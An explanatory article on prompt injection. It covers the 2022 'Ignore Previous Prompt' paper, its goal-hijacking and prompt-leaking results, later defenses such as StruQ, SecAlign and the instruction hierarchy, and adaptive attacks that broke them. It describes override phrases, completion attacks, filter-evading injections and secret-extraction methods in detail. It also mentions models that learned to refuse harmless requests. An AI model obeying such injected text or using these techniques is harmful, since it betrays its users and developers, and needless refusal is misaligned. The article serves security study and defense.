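# "Ignore Previous Prompt" (2022) and the unsolved problem of prompt injection

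## What prompt injection is and what the 2022 paper measured

Prompt injection is an attack on software built on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. The attacker supplies text that the model treats as an instruction, against the wishes of the software's developers or users. A translation service may then print an insult instead of a translation, or an email assistant may send private messages to a stranger.

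The weakness became public in September 2022. Two months later, *Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022) showed that one typed sentence could make applications built on OpenAI's model GPT-3 abandon their task or reveal their hidden instructions. Fábio Perez and Ian Ribeiro, who worked at AE Studio, a company that builds software and machine-learning systems for clients, described GPT-3 as the language model with the widest commercial use at the time. Later models have the same problem. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey that sorts injections by how attackers construct them, reports broad agreement that developers can contain prompt injection but cannot, in practice, solve it. OWASP, a foundation that publishes security guidance, has ranked it first in every edition of its list of risks to language-model applications since 2023.

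### How an application passed text to GPT-3

OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 through an API, which let a developer's program send text to the model and get text back. This appealed to developers because they did not have to train anything. They could often describe a task in one sentence, and GPT-3 would do it on whatever text followed.

*Early Approaches to Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Prompt Injection Defense* (Sandoval, Fenchenko and Chen, 2025) gives the example of a tool that corrects grammar. The developer writes a template, "Correct this to standard English:", with a gap after the colon. The tool inserts the user's sentence into the gap, sends the result to GPT-3 as a single string, and shows the user the reply. All the text that the model receives before it answers is the prompt. The developer's fixed part of it, which users normally do not see, is the system prompt. Later chat models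 have a separate slot for the system prompt, but GPT-3 applications put it in the same string as the user's text.

Now suppose the user adds a second sentence, a command to disregard everything else and print a hostile phrase. GPT-3 should correct the grammar of both sentences and return them, because the command is part of the text the developer wants corrected. But the string now contains two instructions, with no record that the developer wrote one and the user wrote the other. Only the tool's code had that information, and it was lost when the code joined the pieces. As Sandoval and colleagues put it, the model "has no way of distinguishing" the developer's instructions from the user's.

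Damianakis and Psounis trace the whole class of attacks to this design. Any sequence of tokens (the word fragments a model reads) can influence what the model does next, wherever it appears in the prompt. This also made GPT-3 useful, because a developer could turn it into a translator or a proofreader just by writing a sentence.

### How the problem came to light

The company Preamble made the first report privately, in an email to OpenAI on 3 May 2022. It warned that injected text could disrupt classification tasks on text-davinci-002, then the most capable version of GPT-3. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), OpenAI confirmed receipt within 30 minutes. Preamble sent more examples the next day and published the correspondence on 22 September.

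Early in September, the academic paper *Evaluating the Susceptibility of Pre-Trained Language Models via Handcrafted Adversarial Examples* (Branch, Cefalu and colleagues, 2022), from Preamble and Tufts University, had already described the flaw. The researchers wrote 40 prompts that told a model to ignore its earlier instructions and give an item a false label. They show a case in which GPT-3 gave the false label a higher probability than the true one, by a margin of nearly 14%. Their success rates, 42.5% to 67.5%, come from three smaller BERT-type models. These models fill in missing words and are not trained to follow instructions, so an answer may have changed only because a word in the text made that same word a more likely prediction. The rates are therefore weak evidence about GPT-3.

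Prompt injection drew wider attention on 11 September, when Riley Goodside publicly posted examples. Goodside asked GPT-3 to translate a sentence from English into French, but the sentence contained an instruction to ignore the directions and give a joke phrase as the translation. GPT-3 printed the joke phrase, and did so again after Goodside added a warning to the prompt that the text might contain such tricks.

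The programmer Simon Willison named the problem the next day in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). He took the name from SQL injection, an old attack on programs that build database commands by joining fixed text to whatever a user types. The attacker types part of a command, such as one that deletes a table. Willison also got GPT-3 to repeat its own template, and pointed out that a carefully written template might be the most valuable thing a young company owned. Within days, strangers used prompt injection to steer a recruitment company's Twitter bot.

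In *Import AI 303*, a newsletter of 19 September, Clark (2022) drew a second comparison, with adversarial examples, which are images subtly altered so that a computer vision system misclassifies them. Researchers had found these very hard to deal with. Clark noted that most of the fixes relied on larger models and broader training data, and that even those did not always work.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

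The cases so far are direct injections, where the attacker is the user. In indirect injection, the attacker plants the text in material the model reads while it works, such as a web page, an email or a file, and the user may be innocent. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) gives the example of an assistant that reads and writes a person's email. A third party feeds it text that makes it forward the person's emails.

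Perez and Ribeiro divided attacks into two types by their result. Goal hijacking makes the model drop its assigned task and produce what the attacker wants, and prompt leaking makes it reveal its hidden instructions. A leaked prompt exposes the developer's work and can help an attacker design the next attempt.

People often confuse both with jailbreaking, which means getting a model to break its maker's content rules. Willison (2024) complained of repeatedly seeing one term used for the other. Damianakis and Psounis distinguish the two by what the attack overrides. Someone who makes a support bot recommend a competitor has injected a prompt, even though the model's maker has no rule against recommending competitors. Talking a bare model into producing forbidden content is jailbreaking, since there is no application whose instructions could be overridden. A single text can both inject a prompt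 and jailbreak the model.

Damianakis and Psounis also give a formal definition. They write the model's input as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt, u the user's message, and d any other material, such as retrieved documents or the output of tools. The model should follow s and u and treat d purely as content. An attacker inserts a text x into u (direct injection) or into d (indirect injection). The model produces a response R, and a judge decides whether R achieves the attacker's aim O in violation of the rules in force. The attacker looks for the text x that brings this probability as near as possible to its upper limit:

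sup over x of Pr[JUDGE(R, O) = True]

An attack succeeds with some probability, rather than always or never, because models choose their words partly at random. Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim, but that rate covers only the texts they tried. The attacker needs the best text, which may succeed far more often than any text in the test. Nobody can try every possible text to find it, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows about 10^250 texts of 50 tokens.

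In these terms the 2022 experiments concern s and u alone. They tested direct injection and left d empty.

### The PromptInject framework

Perez and Ribeiro presented their work at the ML Safety Workshop of NeurIPS 2022, a major machine-learning conference. According to AE Studio's *Large Language Model Misbehavior is Dangerous*, the workshop accepted over one hundred papers and gave ten of them best paper awards. Theirs won one in the adversarial robustness category.

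Their tool, PromptInject, builds attacks from interchangeable parts, so a researcher can change one part and see the effect. It starts from an application prompt. Perez and Ribeiro took 35 of these from OpenAI's page of GPT-3 examples for developers. The tasks included grammar correction, question answering, summarization and turning a description into code.

The tool puts an attack where a user's text would go. The attack contains a command to ignore the instructions and do something else. It may also have a delimiter, a run of characters that separates the command from the text before it. For goal hijacking, it also has a target string, the phrase the attacker wants the model to print. The researcher then chooses a version of GPT-3 and its settings, including temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is. The tool sends the assembled string to the model and collects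 the answer.

The framework scores an attack by comparing the model's answer with the target string in a goal hijacking test, and with the application's own prompt in a leaking test. Sandoval and colleagues, who ran the framework at New York University in 2022 and report reproducing its results, used the Levenshtein distance, which counts the single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into another. They converted it to a similarity score, with 100 for identical strings, and counted an attack as successful above a set threshold. This method takes little computation and no human judgment, but it misses some damage, since a model that gave away its instructions in a loose paraphrase would score low.

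### Goal hijacking

The table gives the rates that Perez and Ribeiro report for goal hijacking, each as a mean with its standard deviation.

| Part varied | Value | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attack wording | Ignore and "say" | 35.7 ± 3.7% |
| | Ignore and "print" | 43.6 ± 1.4% |
| | Ignore and "print", in capitals | 40.7 ± 1.4% |
| Delimiter | None | 43.6 ± 2.7% |
| | 4 characters | 52.2 ± 1.4% |
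| | 10 characters | 58.6 ± 1.6% |
| | 20 characters | 56.4 ± 2.7% |
| Target string | "Kill all humans" | 49.3 ± 2.7% |
| | "I hate humans" | 58.6 ± 1.6% |
| | A harmless phrase | 70.0 ± 3.7% |
| Model | text-ada-001 | 13.8 ± 2.2% |
| | text-babbage-001 | 29.5 ± 5.9% |
| | text-curie-001 | 23.8 ± 3.9% |
| | text-davinci-001 | 30.5 ± 3.9% |
| | text-davinci-002 | 58.6 ± 1.6% |

The main result is an attack success rate of 58.6%, equivalent to about 20 of the 35 applications. The attack required no knowledge of how GPT-3 works inside. Replacing the verb "say" with "print" raised the rate by eight percentage points, and adding a ten-character delimiter raised it from 43.6% to 58.6%, or about five more applications. Perez and Ribeiro conclude that longer delimiters help the attacker, but this held only up to ten characters; at twenty, the rate was slightly lower. Their broader conclusion, that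 people with little skill can carry out these attacks by trial and error, follows directly from the results.

The average success rate of 58.6% had a reported standard deviation of 1.6 points across runs. If the attack had independently had a 58.6% chance of succeeding on each of the 35 applications in every run, the standard deviation would have been about eight points (√(0.586 × 0.414 / 35) ≈ 0.083). For most applications, then, the attack must have either succeeded nearly every time or failed nearly every time. On these figures, an attacker gained more from rewording an attack than from repeating it, which fits a little awkwardly with Perez and Ribeiro's emphasis on GPT-3's randomness. They argue that this randomness lets an attacker repeat an attempt until it works. An application with a higher temperature might have behaved differently.

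The 58.6% success rate is a less certain guide to other applications. Perez and Ribeiro chose the best combination of parts using the same 35 prompts on which they reported its success, and combinations chosen this way tend to do somewhat worse on new prompts. The exaggeration is probably modest, because they tried only a handful of options for each part. The small number of prompts matters more. Even if the 35 were a random sample of applications, the rate among all applications could lie anywhere between roughly 42% and 75%, and these prompts were a vendor's demonstrations. AE Studio's description of the result as an attack on GPT-3 "in production settings" overstates the experiment, which involved no deployed product.

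Attacks succeeded 70.0% of the time with a harmless target phrase and 49.3% with "Kill all humans", a gap of about seven applications. OpenAI's training may have made GPT-3 somewhat less likely to print violent text. If so, that effect depended on the phrase's content and gave no protection against the takeover itself, since attacks with the harmless phrase succeeded more often. But the experiment used only three phrases, and they differed in more than their hostility, so the gap may have another cause. All three would only have put a few words on a screen, so the experiment gives no estimate of how often an attacker could have obtained something of value, such as working malicious code.

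From their comparison of models, Perez and Ribeiro argue that more capable models are more vulnerable, so the problem may grow as models improve. This is plausible because, as Sandoval and colleagues observe, a model trained only to translate could hardly obey an injected command, whereas a model that follows arbitrary instructions will follow an attacker's as well. If they are right, using a larger model, the remedy Clark had described for images, might make matters worse for text.

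The results only partly support the claim. The attack's success rate rose by 17 percentage points from text-ada-001, with 350 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to text-davinci-001, with 175 billion. The rise was not steady, since the attack succeeded less often on text-curie-001 than on the smaller text-babbage-001. The largest jump, from 30.5% to 58.6%, came between text-davinci-001 and its successor, text-davinci-002. Some of that jump may come from the experiment's design. The paper reports the same 58.6 ± 1.6% for the ten-character delimiter, for "I hate humans" and for text-davinci-002, which suggests that Perez and Ribeiro tuned the attack on that model before trying it on the others. An attack tuned on text-ada-001 might have narrowed the gap. All five models also came from one company and one model family, so the results are weak evidence for a general rule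 about capability.

### Prompt leaking

Leaking the prompt was harder. A plain command to ignore the instructions and print the prompt succeeded in 2.9% of attempts, or one application in 35, with no variation between runs. When Perez and Ribeiro disguised the request as a proofreading job, the rate rose to 12.1%. Another small change to the wording raised it to 23.6%, or about eight applications.

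A tester who stopped after the first wording would have reported that GPT-3 applications hardly ever leak their prompts. Rewording the request raised the rate eightfold, with the same applications and the same technique. A low rate in such a test may therefore mean that the application is robust, or only that the tester has not yet found a wording that works. There is also no reason to treat 23.6% as the maximum, since it is only the highest rate among three wordings.

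Perez and Ribeiro did not test a defense in either experiment. OpenAI wrote its sample prompts to illustrate tasks, and the rates are for applications that their developers had done nothing to protect.

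## The fixes expected in 2022 and how they did on fixed tests

Developers began proposing defenses within a day of Goodside's examples. Some reworded their prompts, and others wanted a second AI model to screen the text. Researchers tried training models further on examples of attacks. Willison hoped that model makers would separate a developer's instructions from a user's text, as databases had done to stop SQL injection.

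### Better prompts, AI filters and separate inputs

Some fixes only required rewording the prompt. When the warning in the prompt failed, Goodside suggested putting the user's text in quotation marks, using a standard format that shows where text begins and ends. GPT-3 then translated the attack like any other sentence. But Brian Mastenbrook got past the quotation marks with a text that contained a finished translation followed by a new command. Other developers suggested placing their own instruction after the user's text. Willison later called it "almost laughable" to defend a system by begging it not to fall for attacks.

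A more popular idea was an AI filter, a model that would check the user's text for attacks or check the answer for signs that an attack had worked. Willison rejected this in *You can't solve AI security problems with more AI*, an essay published on 17 September 2022. Such a filter is itself a language model, so an attacker can give it instructions too. Marco Buono wrote a text that told an AI translator to print a joke and told the detector to report no injection, and both commands worked. Filters also block innocent text. A translation service that rejects anything resembling an attack cannot translate an article about prompt injection.

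Willison's main objection was that nobody could be sure a filter worked. Programmers have a fix for SQL injection that works whenever they apply it, and if they forget to, they know how to repair the mistake. Nobody understands language models well enough to give the same assurance about a filter. If a filter stops 99% of attacks, attackers will look for the ones it misses. Willison (2022) added in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that developers would have to start again with each new version of the model.

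Selvi (2022) was more hopeful. In *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, written for the security firm NCC Group, Selvi proposed a trial run in which the application asks the model to repeat a random code and adds the user's text. If the model returns anything else, the text has overridden the instruction and the application rejects it. Selvi admitted that some attacks would pass the trial and still work on the real prompt, so he combined it with limits on the length and characters of the input, checks on the output, and monitoring. Selvi argued that these layers together could make a harmful attack "nearly impossible" but gave no measurements. Willison accepted that 95% protection might be enough for some applications, so the two differed mainly over how much a small remaining risk would matter.

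Both looked to model makers for a proper solution. Willison wanted an API with one input for instructions and another for untrusted text, and asked for formal research proving that this could give "rock-solid protection". OpenAI already had a model with two such inputs, text-davinci-edit-001, but attacks placed in the second input still worked because the model followed instructions from both. By April 2023 Willison thought real separation "extremely difficult, if not impossible" with the existing design of language models. Researchers could still try to train a model to respect the boundary between instructions and untrusted text.

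### Fine-tuning GPT-3 to ignore tagged text

In 2022, Sandoval and colleagues put the user's text between an opening and a closing tag, then fine-tuned GPT-3 models not to follow instructions inside the tags. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. Their examples covered translation, grammar correction, sentiment analysis and summarization. When the tagged text contained an attack, the correct answer treated the attack as text to process. For example, a grammar tool would correct the attacker's command and return it.

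They ran PromptInject's attacks before and after fine-tuning. The table gives the success rates.

| Model | Goal hijacking, before | Goal hijacking, after | Prompt leaking, before | Prompt leaking, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 26% | 0% | 2.86% | 2.86% |
| Babbage | 31% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Curie | 18% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Davinci | 24.28% | Not fine-tuned | 0% | Not fine-tuned |
| GPT-2 | 7.85% | Not fine-tuned | 4.28% | Not fine-tuned |
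| T-5 (Google) | 8.57% | Not fine-tuned | 2.86% | Not fine-tuned |
| OPT (Meta) | 45.71% | Not fine-tuned | 2.86% | Not fine-tuned |

The success rate of goal hijacking fell to 0% on all three fine-tuned models. Davinci was too expensive to fine-tune. The results show little about whether fine-tuning prevents prompt leaking, because those attacks rarely worked even before fine-tuning.

The zeros are weaker evidence than they look. The training example that Sandoval and colleagues print contains a command very close to PromptInject's, with the same target phrase, "I hate humans", so the models may just have learned to recognize that command. OpenAI's fine-tuning service also started from base GPT-3 models, which lacked the instruction training of the versions tested beforehand. The fine-tuned models may have resisted because they had learned four tasks but not how to obey arbitrary commands.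 Fine-tuning on the same tasks without any attacks would have helped separate these explanations, but the paper doesn't report that comparison. It also doesn't report how well the fine-tuned models still performed those tasks. Sandoval and colleagues now acknowledge that the method generalizes poorly to new attacks, and call their earlier expectation "overly optimistic".

### Whether more capable models are more vulnerable

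Sandoval and colleagues agree with Perez and Ribeiro that more capable models are more vulnerable. They write that Davinci, the largest GPT-3 model, appears four times as vulnerable as Ada, the smallest. But their tables show success rates of 24.28% for Davinci and 26% for Ada, and no trend with size across the study's four GPT-3 models. The claim may come from Perez and Ribeiro's results, where the ratio is about four (58.6% for text-davinci-002 against 13.8% for text-ada-001).

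The Davinci model in that study was text-davinci-003, the successor to text-davinci-002. Its rate was less than half of its predecessor's 58.6%, when it should have been higher if each more capable version were more vulnerable. The two studies averaged over different sets of attacks, so their rates are not directly comparable. But Ada's rate almost doubled, from 13.8% to 26%, so the ranking of models evidently depends on which attacks the tester chooses.

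Size also probably doesn't explain the jump that Perez and Ribeiro found between text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002. Both belonged to the largest class of GPT-3 models, and OpenAI had changed the training between them. The results for GPT-2 also suggest that training matters. The version that Sandoval and colleagues list has 1.5 billion parameters, over four times as many as Ada, yet attacks on it succeeded less than a third as often. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 only to continue text, and Sandoval and colleagues observed that it wrote something related to the attack without following the attack's instructions.

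OPT does not fit this explanation. Meta trained the standard version only to continue text, yet its rate was the highest in the study. OPT may often have repeated the attacker's phrase without following the command, and a score based on matching text would count both the same way.

Still, these experiments suggest that once a model can follow an injected instruction at all, its training matters more than its size. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) similarly calls standard instruction training a "core contributor" to the problem, because it leads models to follow instructions anywhere in the prompt. If that is right, developers can make a model less vulnerable without making it less capable.

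### StruQ and SecAlign

StruQ has the two inputs that Willison wanted, one for the instruction and one for the data. Ordinary code joins them with delimiters made of reserved tokens. An attacker cannot forge these delimiters because the code deletes anything in the data that would produce the reserved tokens. It repeats the deletion until nothing changes, since removing one delimiter can bring together the pieces of another.

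The researchers then trained the model to respect it. They left half of the examples in a standard set of instructions unchanged. In most of the rest, they added a second instruction to the data, either alone or after a fake answer to the original task. The correct response always ignored the added instruction. The fake answers imitate a completion attack, which makes the developer's task look finished so that the model moves on to the attacker's.

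Chen, Piet and colleagues compared these models with undefended ones. Against an undefended Llama model with seven billion parameters, commands to ignore previous instructions succeeded 12% of the time, and completion attacks with the real delimiters succeeded 96% of the time. StruQ reduced the success rate of every handwritten attack to 2% or less on both Llama and Mistral, another open model, and hardly affected the quality of the models' answers. Chen, Piet and colleagues tested many types of attack and checked that the models remained useful, so their evidence is better than the New York University study's.

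StruQ did much worse against programs that search for an effective attack on each task. One of these, Tree of Attacks with Pruning, uses a language model to write the attacks, and succeeded 9% of the time on Llama and 36% on Mistral. Another, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, uses the target model's internal calculations to choose tokens, and succeeded 58% of the time on Llama and 56% on Mistral. According to the researchers, this happened because StruQ's training attacks were unrelated to the developer's task, whereas 68% of the attacks from Tree of Attacks with Pruning were closely related to it in meaning.

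Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, identified another weakness in this training. For a prompt x that contains an attack, let y_w be the answer to the developer's instruction and y_l the answer to the attacker's. StruQ minimizes

−log p(y_w | x)

which makes the right answer more likely. In a classifier with a few labels, raising the probability of the right label necessarily lowers the others. A language model has a vast number of possible answers, so y_w can become more likely while y_l remains likely too. SecAlign shows the model both answers and trains it to prefer y_w. This needs no human judges, because the researchers insert the attack themselves and know which answer belongs to which instruction.

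SecAlign reduced the success rate of handwritten attacks to 0% on five models, and that of most search-based attacks to under 10%. Its training included only two simple types of attack, so the defense extended to attacks the models had not seen.

### OpenAI's instruction hierarchy

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, compared a language model to an operating system in which every program has full control of the machine. Operating systems avoid this by giving programs different privileges, and the OpenAI researchers proposed doing the same for instructions. System messages would outrank users, and users would outrank tool output, such as a retrieved web page. As Willison explained in a note on the paper, the model can still follow a lower-ranked instruction if it fits with those above it. A tutoring program can answer in Spanish if a student asks, but should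 not reveal answers that its developer told it to withhold.

Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on artificial conflicts between these ranks. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the method to five ranks and trains the model to prefer the higher-ranked instruction more strongly when the two sources are further apart in rank.

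GPT-4o mini, in July 2024, was the first model available to developers in which OpenAI used the hierarchy. When asked whether the hierarchy should stop the "ignore all previous instructions" attack, Olivier Godement of OpenAI replied "That's exactly it", according to BTW Media's *gpt 4o mini tackles the ignore all previous instructions trick*. Within days, the security researcher Johann Rehberger tested the model and concluded that system instructions were "still not a security boundary" (Willison, 2024, *Breaking Instruction Hierarchy in OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini*).

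### IH-Challenge

In March 2026 OpenAI released a set of training tasks for the hierarchy, which by then had a separate rank for developers between system and user. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the rule with sets. Let B₀ be all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the responses that the source at rank i would accept. Starting from the highest rank,

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if some response satisfies both, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

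Suppose a developer requires answers in a certain data format. If a user asks for a poem, the model can write one in that format. If the user asks for plain text, no response can satisfy both the developer and the user, so the model ignores the user's request.

The rule settles explicit conflicts, but many injections do not contradict any other instruction. For example, a user may ask for a summary of a web page where an attacker has written that the summary should also be sent to a certain address. A literal reading of the rule would allow this because it does not conflict with the user's request, so the model has to infer that the user would object.

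OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives three reasons why the hierarchy is hard to teach by reinforcement learning, which reinforces a model's high-scoring responses. First, a model may fail a task because the instructions are complicated, even though it ranked them correctly. Second, conflicts can be subtle, and a second model that judges the responses makes mistakes. Third, models learn shortcuts, such as refusing harmless requests.

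Guo and colleagues therefore chose simple tasks that a short Python program can grade. For example, a higher-ranked message might require the word "kiwi" in every response, and the program checks whether it is there. A second language model fills the blank lower-ranked message with an attack. It tries the attack on the model in training, checks whether it worked, and revises it within a fixed number of attempts. The grading program works for any attack because it checks only whether the response follows the higher-ranked instruction.

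Some tasks penalize refusal. In one, the developer gives the model a password and says it is not confidential, so the model should reveal it on request. When the researchers left these tasks out, the model refused too much, but it would have looked better judged by robustness alone. Its average robustness rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, while its score on tests for unnecessary refusal fell from 95.0% to 83.1%.

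The table gives results for GPT-5-Mini before and after this training. Higher is better in every row.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness over 16 benchmarks | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| TensorTrust, developer against user | 76% | 91% |
| System against developer | 86% | 86% |
| OpenAI's internal prompt injection test | 44% | 100% |
| CyberSecEval 2 | 88% | 91% |
| Avoiding unnecessary refusals, IH-Challenge tasks | 79% | 100% |
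| Chat answers preferred to those of OpenAI's o1 | 71% | 66% |
| User preference score | 46% | 40% |

The average failure rate over the 16 benchmarks fell from 15.9% to 5.9%. Several of the benchmarks differ considerably from the training tasks, so the model's improvement extended beyond those tasks. The training also modestly reduced the quality of its chat answers.

OpenAI's internal test is a fixed set of attacks on agents, which are models that take actions through tools. The attacks try to make the model do things like send malicious emails. The trained model resisted all of them, so the test can't measure further improvement. But the same model failed 9% of the time on CyberSecEval 2, a public benchmark that includes prompt injection.

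Guo and colleagues also tested some of the fixes proposed in 2022. Repeating the higher-ranked instruction after the lower-ranked text made the original GPT-5-Mini more robust but slightly less capable. Once the model had learned the hierarchy, such additions did little for its robustness on these tests and reduced its capability more, and some made it less robust as well.

### What a low score on a fixed test means

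Fixed tests are useful for comparing two versions of a model on the same attacks, and for measuring how much a defense reduces quality or increases unnecessary refusals. They can also prove that a defense is weak if the attack success rate is high, but a low rate is much weaker evidence that the defense works.

Even an attack on the list may sometimes succeed against a defense that stopped it every time in testing. Chen, Piet and colleagues tried each attack on 208 examples. If an attack fails on all 208, its true success rate could still be as high as 1.4%, at the usual 95% confidence level (1 − 0.05^(1/208) ≈ 0.014). A 1% success rate would leave the defense with the 99% protection that Willison thought inadequate, and someone who made 300 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). Repeated attempts with the same text are rarely fully independent,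 but an attacker can also change the text.

The greater risk comes from attacks that are not on the list. A developer who tested the undefended Llama model only with commands to ignore previous instructions would have found it 88% secure, even though completion attacks succeeded 96% of the time. StruQ stopped both kinds of attack but failed against more than half of Greedy Coordinate Gradient attacks. SecAlign greatly reduced their success rate, but researchers later broke both defenses by adapting their attacks to them, as Willison reported in November 2025.

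## What attackers who adapt to the defense have found

Security engineers assume that attackers will learn how a defense works. The cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even after the enemy obtains its design. The same reasoning applies to prompt injection because researchers publish their defenses and anyone can buy access to a chatbot and experiment on it.

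An adaptive attacker changes the attack to suit the defense. A fixed test leaves this out because its attacks were written without the defense in mind. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers use "adaptive" for two different abilities: knowing how the defense works and learning from repeated attempts against it. An attacker can have both. The attacker may be a person, a search program that tries many variations of a text, or a language model trained to write attacks.

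In Damianakis and Psounis's terms, an adaptive attacker searches for the text most likely to succeed. The highest success rate it finds is usually closer to the true maximum than a fixed test's, but it cannot exceed that maximum, so a low rate may still mean only that the attacker was weak.

### Twelve published defenses

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defenses, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. The paper, by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations, appeared at USENIX Security 2026, a major computer security conference. To find attacks, they used search programs and trained models, and held a competition with over 500 participants. For each defense, they chose the automated attacker they thought most likely to succeed. The table gives the results.

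| Defense | Method | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a prompt optimized to prevent jailbreaks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to resist jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | Every case tested |
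| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to prefer the right answer | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a second model | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a second model | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Makes a trial run with a secret code | Every case tested |
| MELON | Compares two runs of the agent | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Several of these defenses develop ideas from 2022. Prompt Sandwiching, for example, resembles the early advice to put the developer's instruction after the user's text. Nasr and colleagues tested Prompt Sandwiching and Spotlighting on AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which agents do everyday tasks such as handling email. The benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but attacks found by a search program succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defenses. Many of these attacks presented the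 attacker's task as a necessary part of the user's, so reminding the model of the user's request did not help.

Data Sentinel is a trained version of the trial run that Selvi proposed, and the trained attacker got past it in every case. The results for AI filters support Willison's early doubts. Many successful attacks looked like ordinary office messages, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of innocent text. Nasr and colleagues got past several filters at once, but still recommend filters as a lightweight way to stop unsophisticated attackers.

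StruQ and Meta SecAlign, a later version of SecAlign for agents, had the best results on fixed tests. Only 2% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against Meta SecAlign, but 96% of the search program's attacks did. Most of the attacks that succeeded against the trained defenses imitated a system message in ordinary words, which StruQ's deletion of reserved tokens does not prevent. Nasr and colleagues compare this to computer vision, where training on attacks prepared in advance also failed. Models there became meaningfully robust only when researchers generated new attacks against them throughout training.

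The rates can't be used to rank the defenses, because Nasr and colleagues mostly tested each defense on its original benchmark. They also assumed that attackers have a large amount of computing power, and their search program had access to the filters' confidence scores, which an outsider might not. They were testing whether each defense could be broken, not how hard it was to break. A defense that made attacks a hundred times more expensive could therefore score as badly as one that did nothing, though the difference would matter to a company whose attackers have small budgets. The researchers reply that a defense is not secure in the way good cryptography is if a cluster of processors can break it in a day.

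The competition answers the objection better. Participants had limited information about the defenses and limited feedback, yet they succeeded in every scenario. On a subset of cases that allowed a comparison, the search program succeeded in 69% and the participants in 100%. A case counted as a success for the participants if any one of the hundreds of them succeeded, so the 100% does not show how often a typical attacker would succeed. But a public product also faces many attackers at once.

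### Prompt leaking against an attacker that learns

Perez and Ribeiro tested three wordings of a request for the hidden prompt on applications with no defenses. Deep, Emmons and colleagues studied the same problem in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (April 2026), using more than 20,000 attacks on nine setups. Most of this team works for Swept AI, a company that sells this kind of testing.

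The researchers put three secrets, including an authentication token, in the system prompt of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A second copy of Gemini wrote ten attacks per round and used the replies to improve the next ten. Both copies ran with their safety filters off. The table shows when each setup leaked all or nearly all of what the researchers were looking for.

| Setup | Round of near-complete leak |
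|---|---|
| No defense | 9 |
| Screening of the user's text | 39 |
| Rules against revealing credentials | 49 |
| Tags around the user's text | 84 |
| Written ranking of instructions | 247 |
| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | 277 |
| All defenses except the output filter | None in 500 rounds, but fragments leaked |
| Output filter alone | No leak in 500 rounds |
| All defenses together | No leak in 500 rounds |

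Short tests were misleading. Over the first 25 rounds, the setup with rules at both ends of the prompt had a leak rate of 0.4% and revealed only a fragment of the instructions. It later leaked the secrets suddenly, as the other broken defenses did. The order in which the defenses broke is less certain, because the paper gives a single breaking point for each. The "ranking of instructions" was also only stated in the prompt, so its failure is weak evidence about models that OpenAI has trained to follow a hierarchy.

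Deep and colleagues conclude that every defense relying on the model eventually broke, which is true of each one used alone. Combining the defenses, with the output filter left out, greatly limited the damage. Over 500 rounds, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, and none obtained a secret.

The output filter is ordinary code that blocks any reply containing part of the system prompt, and no wording can make it allow an exception. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks, but they describe six runs of 5,000, which would total 30,000.

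The zero is less impressive than either number suggests because the scoring program, like the filter, looked for exact matches with the system prompt. A reply that encoded the secret or spelled it out one character at a time could have passed the filter and still been counted as no leak. PromptInject's scoring could similarly miss paraphrases. Deep and colleagues acknowledge the problem and describe attacks in which the attacker infers information from changes in the model's refusals, without the secret appearing in a reply. Their advice to keep secrets out of prompts altogether is safer because the model then has no secret to leak.

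They also tested three models with the usual safety settings on but no added defense. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 revealed everything within 10 rounds, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 300 rounds to reveal all three secrets in one reply. Each model attacked a copy of itself, so Claude may have been a better defender, a worse attacker or both. This setup also lacked the explicit rule against revealing credentials, which makes it a poor test of whether the models follow their developers' instructions.

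### GPT-Red and the progress of leading models

The best evidence of progress comes from models that OpenAI trained against an automated attacker. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), the company trained the attacker, GPT-Red, by reinforcement learning alongside a varied group of defending models. GPT-Red earned a reward when it caused a real failure, such as a successful injection. The defenders earned rewards for resisting the attack and finishing the original task, so they could not succeed by refusing to work. As the defenders improved, earlier attacks stopped earning rewards, and GPT-Red had to find new ones.

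Each training scenario specified what GPT-Red could control, such as part of a file, an email or a web page. Training GPT-Red took about as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest runs of post-training, the stage after a model's initial training on text. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. It does not make GPT-Red publicly available.

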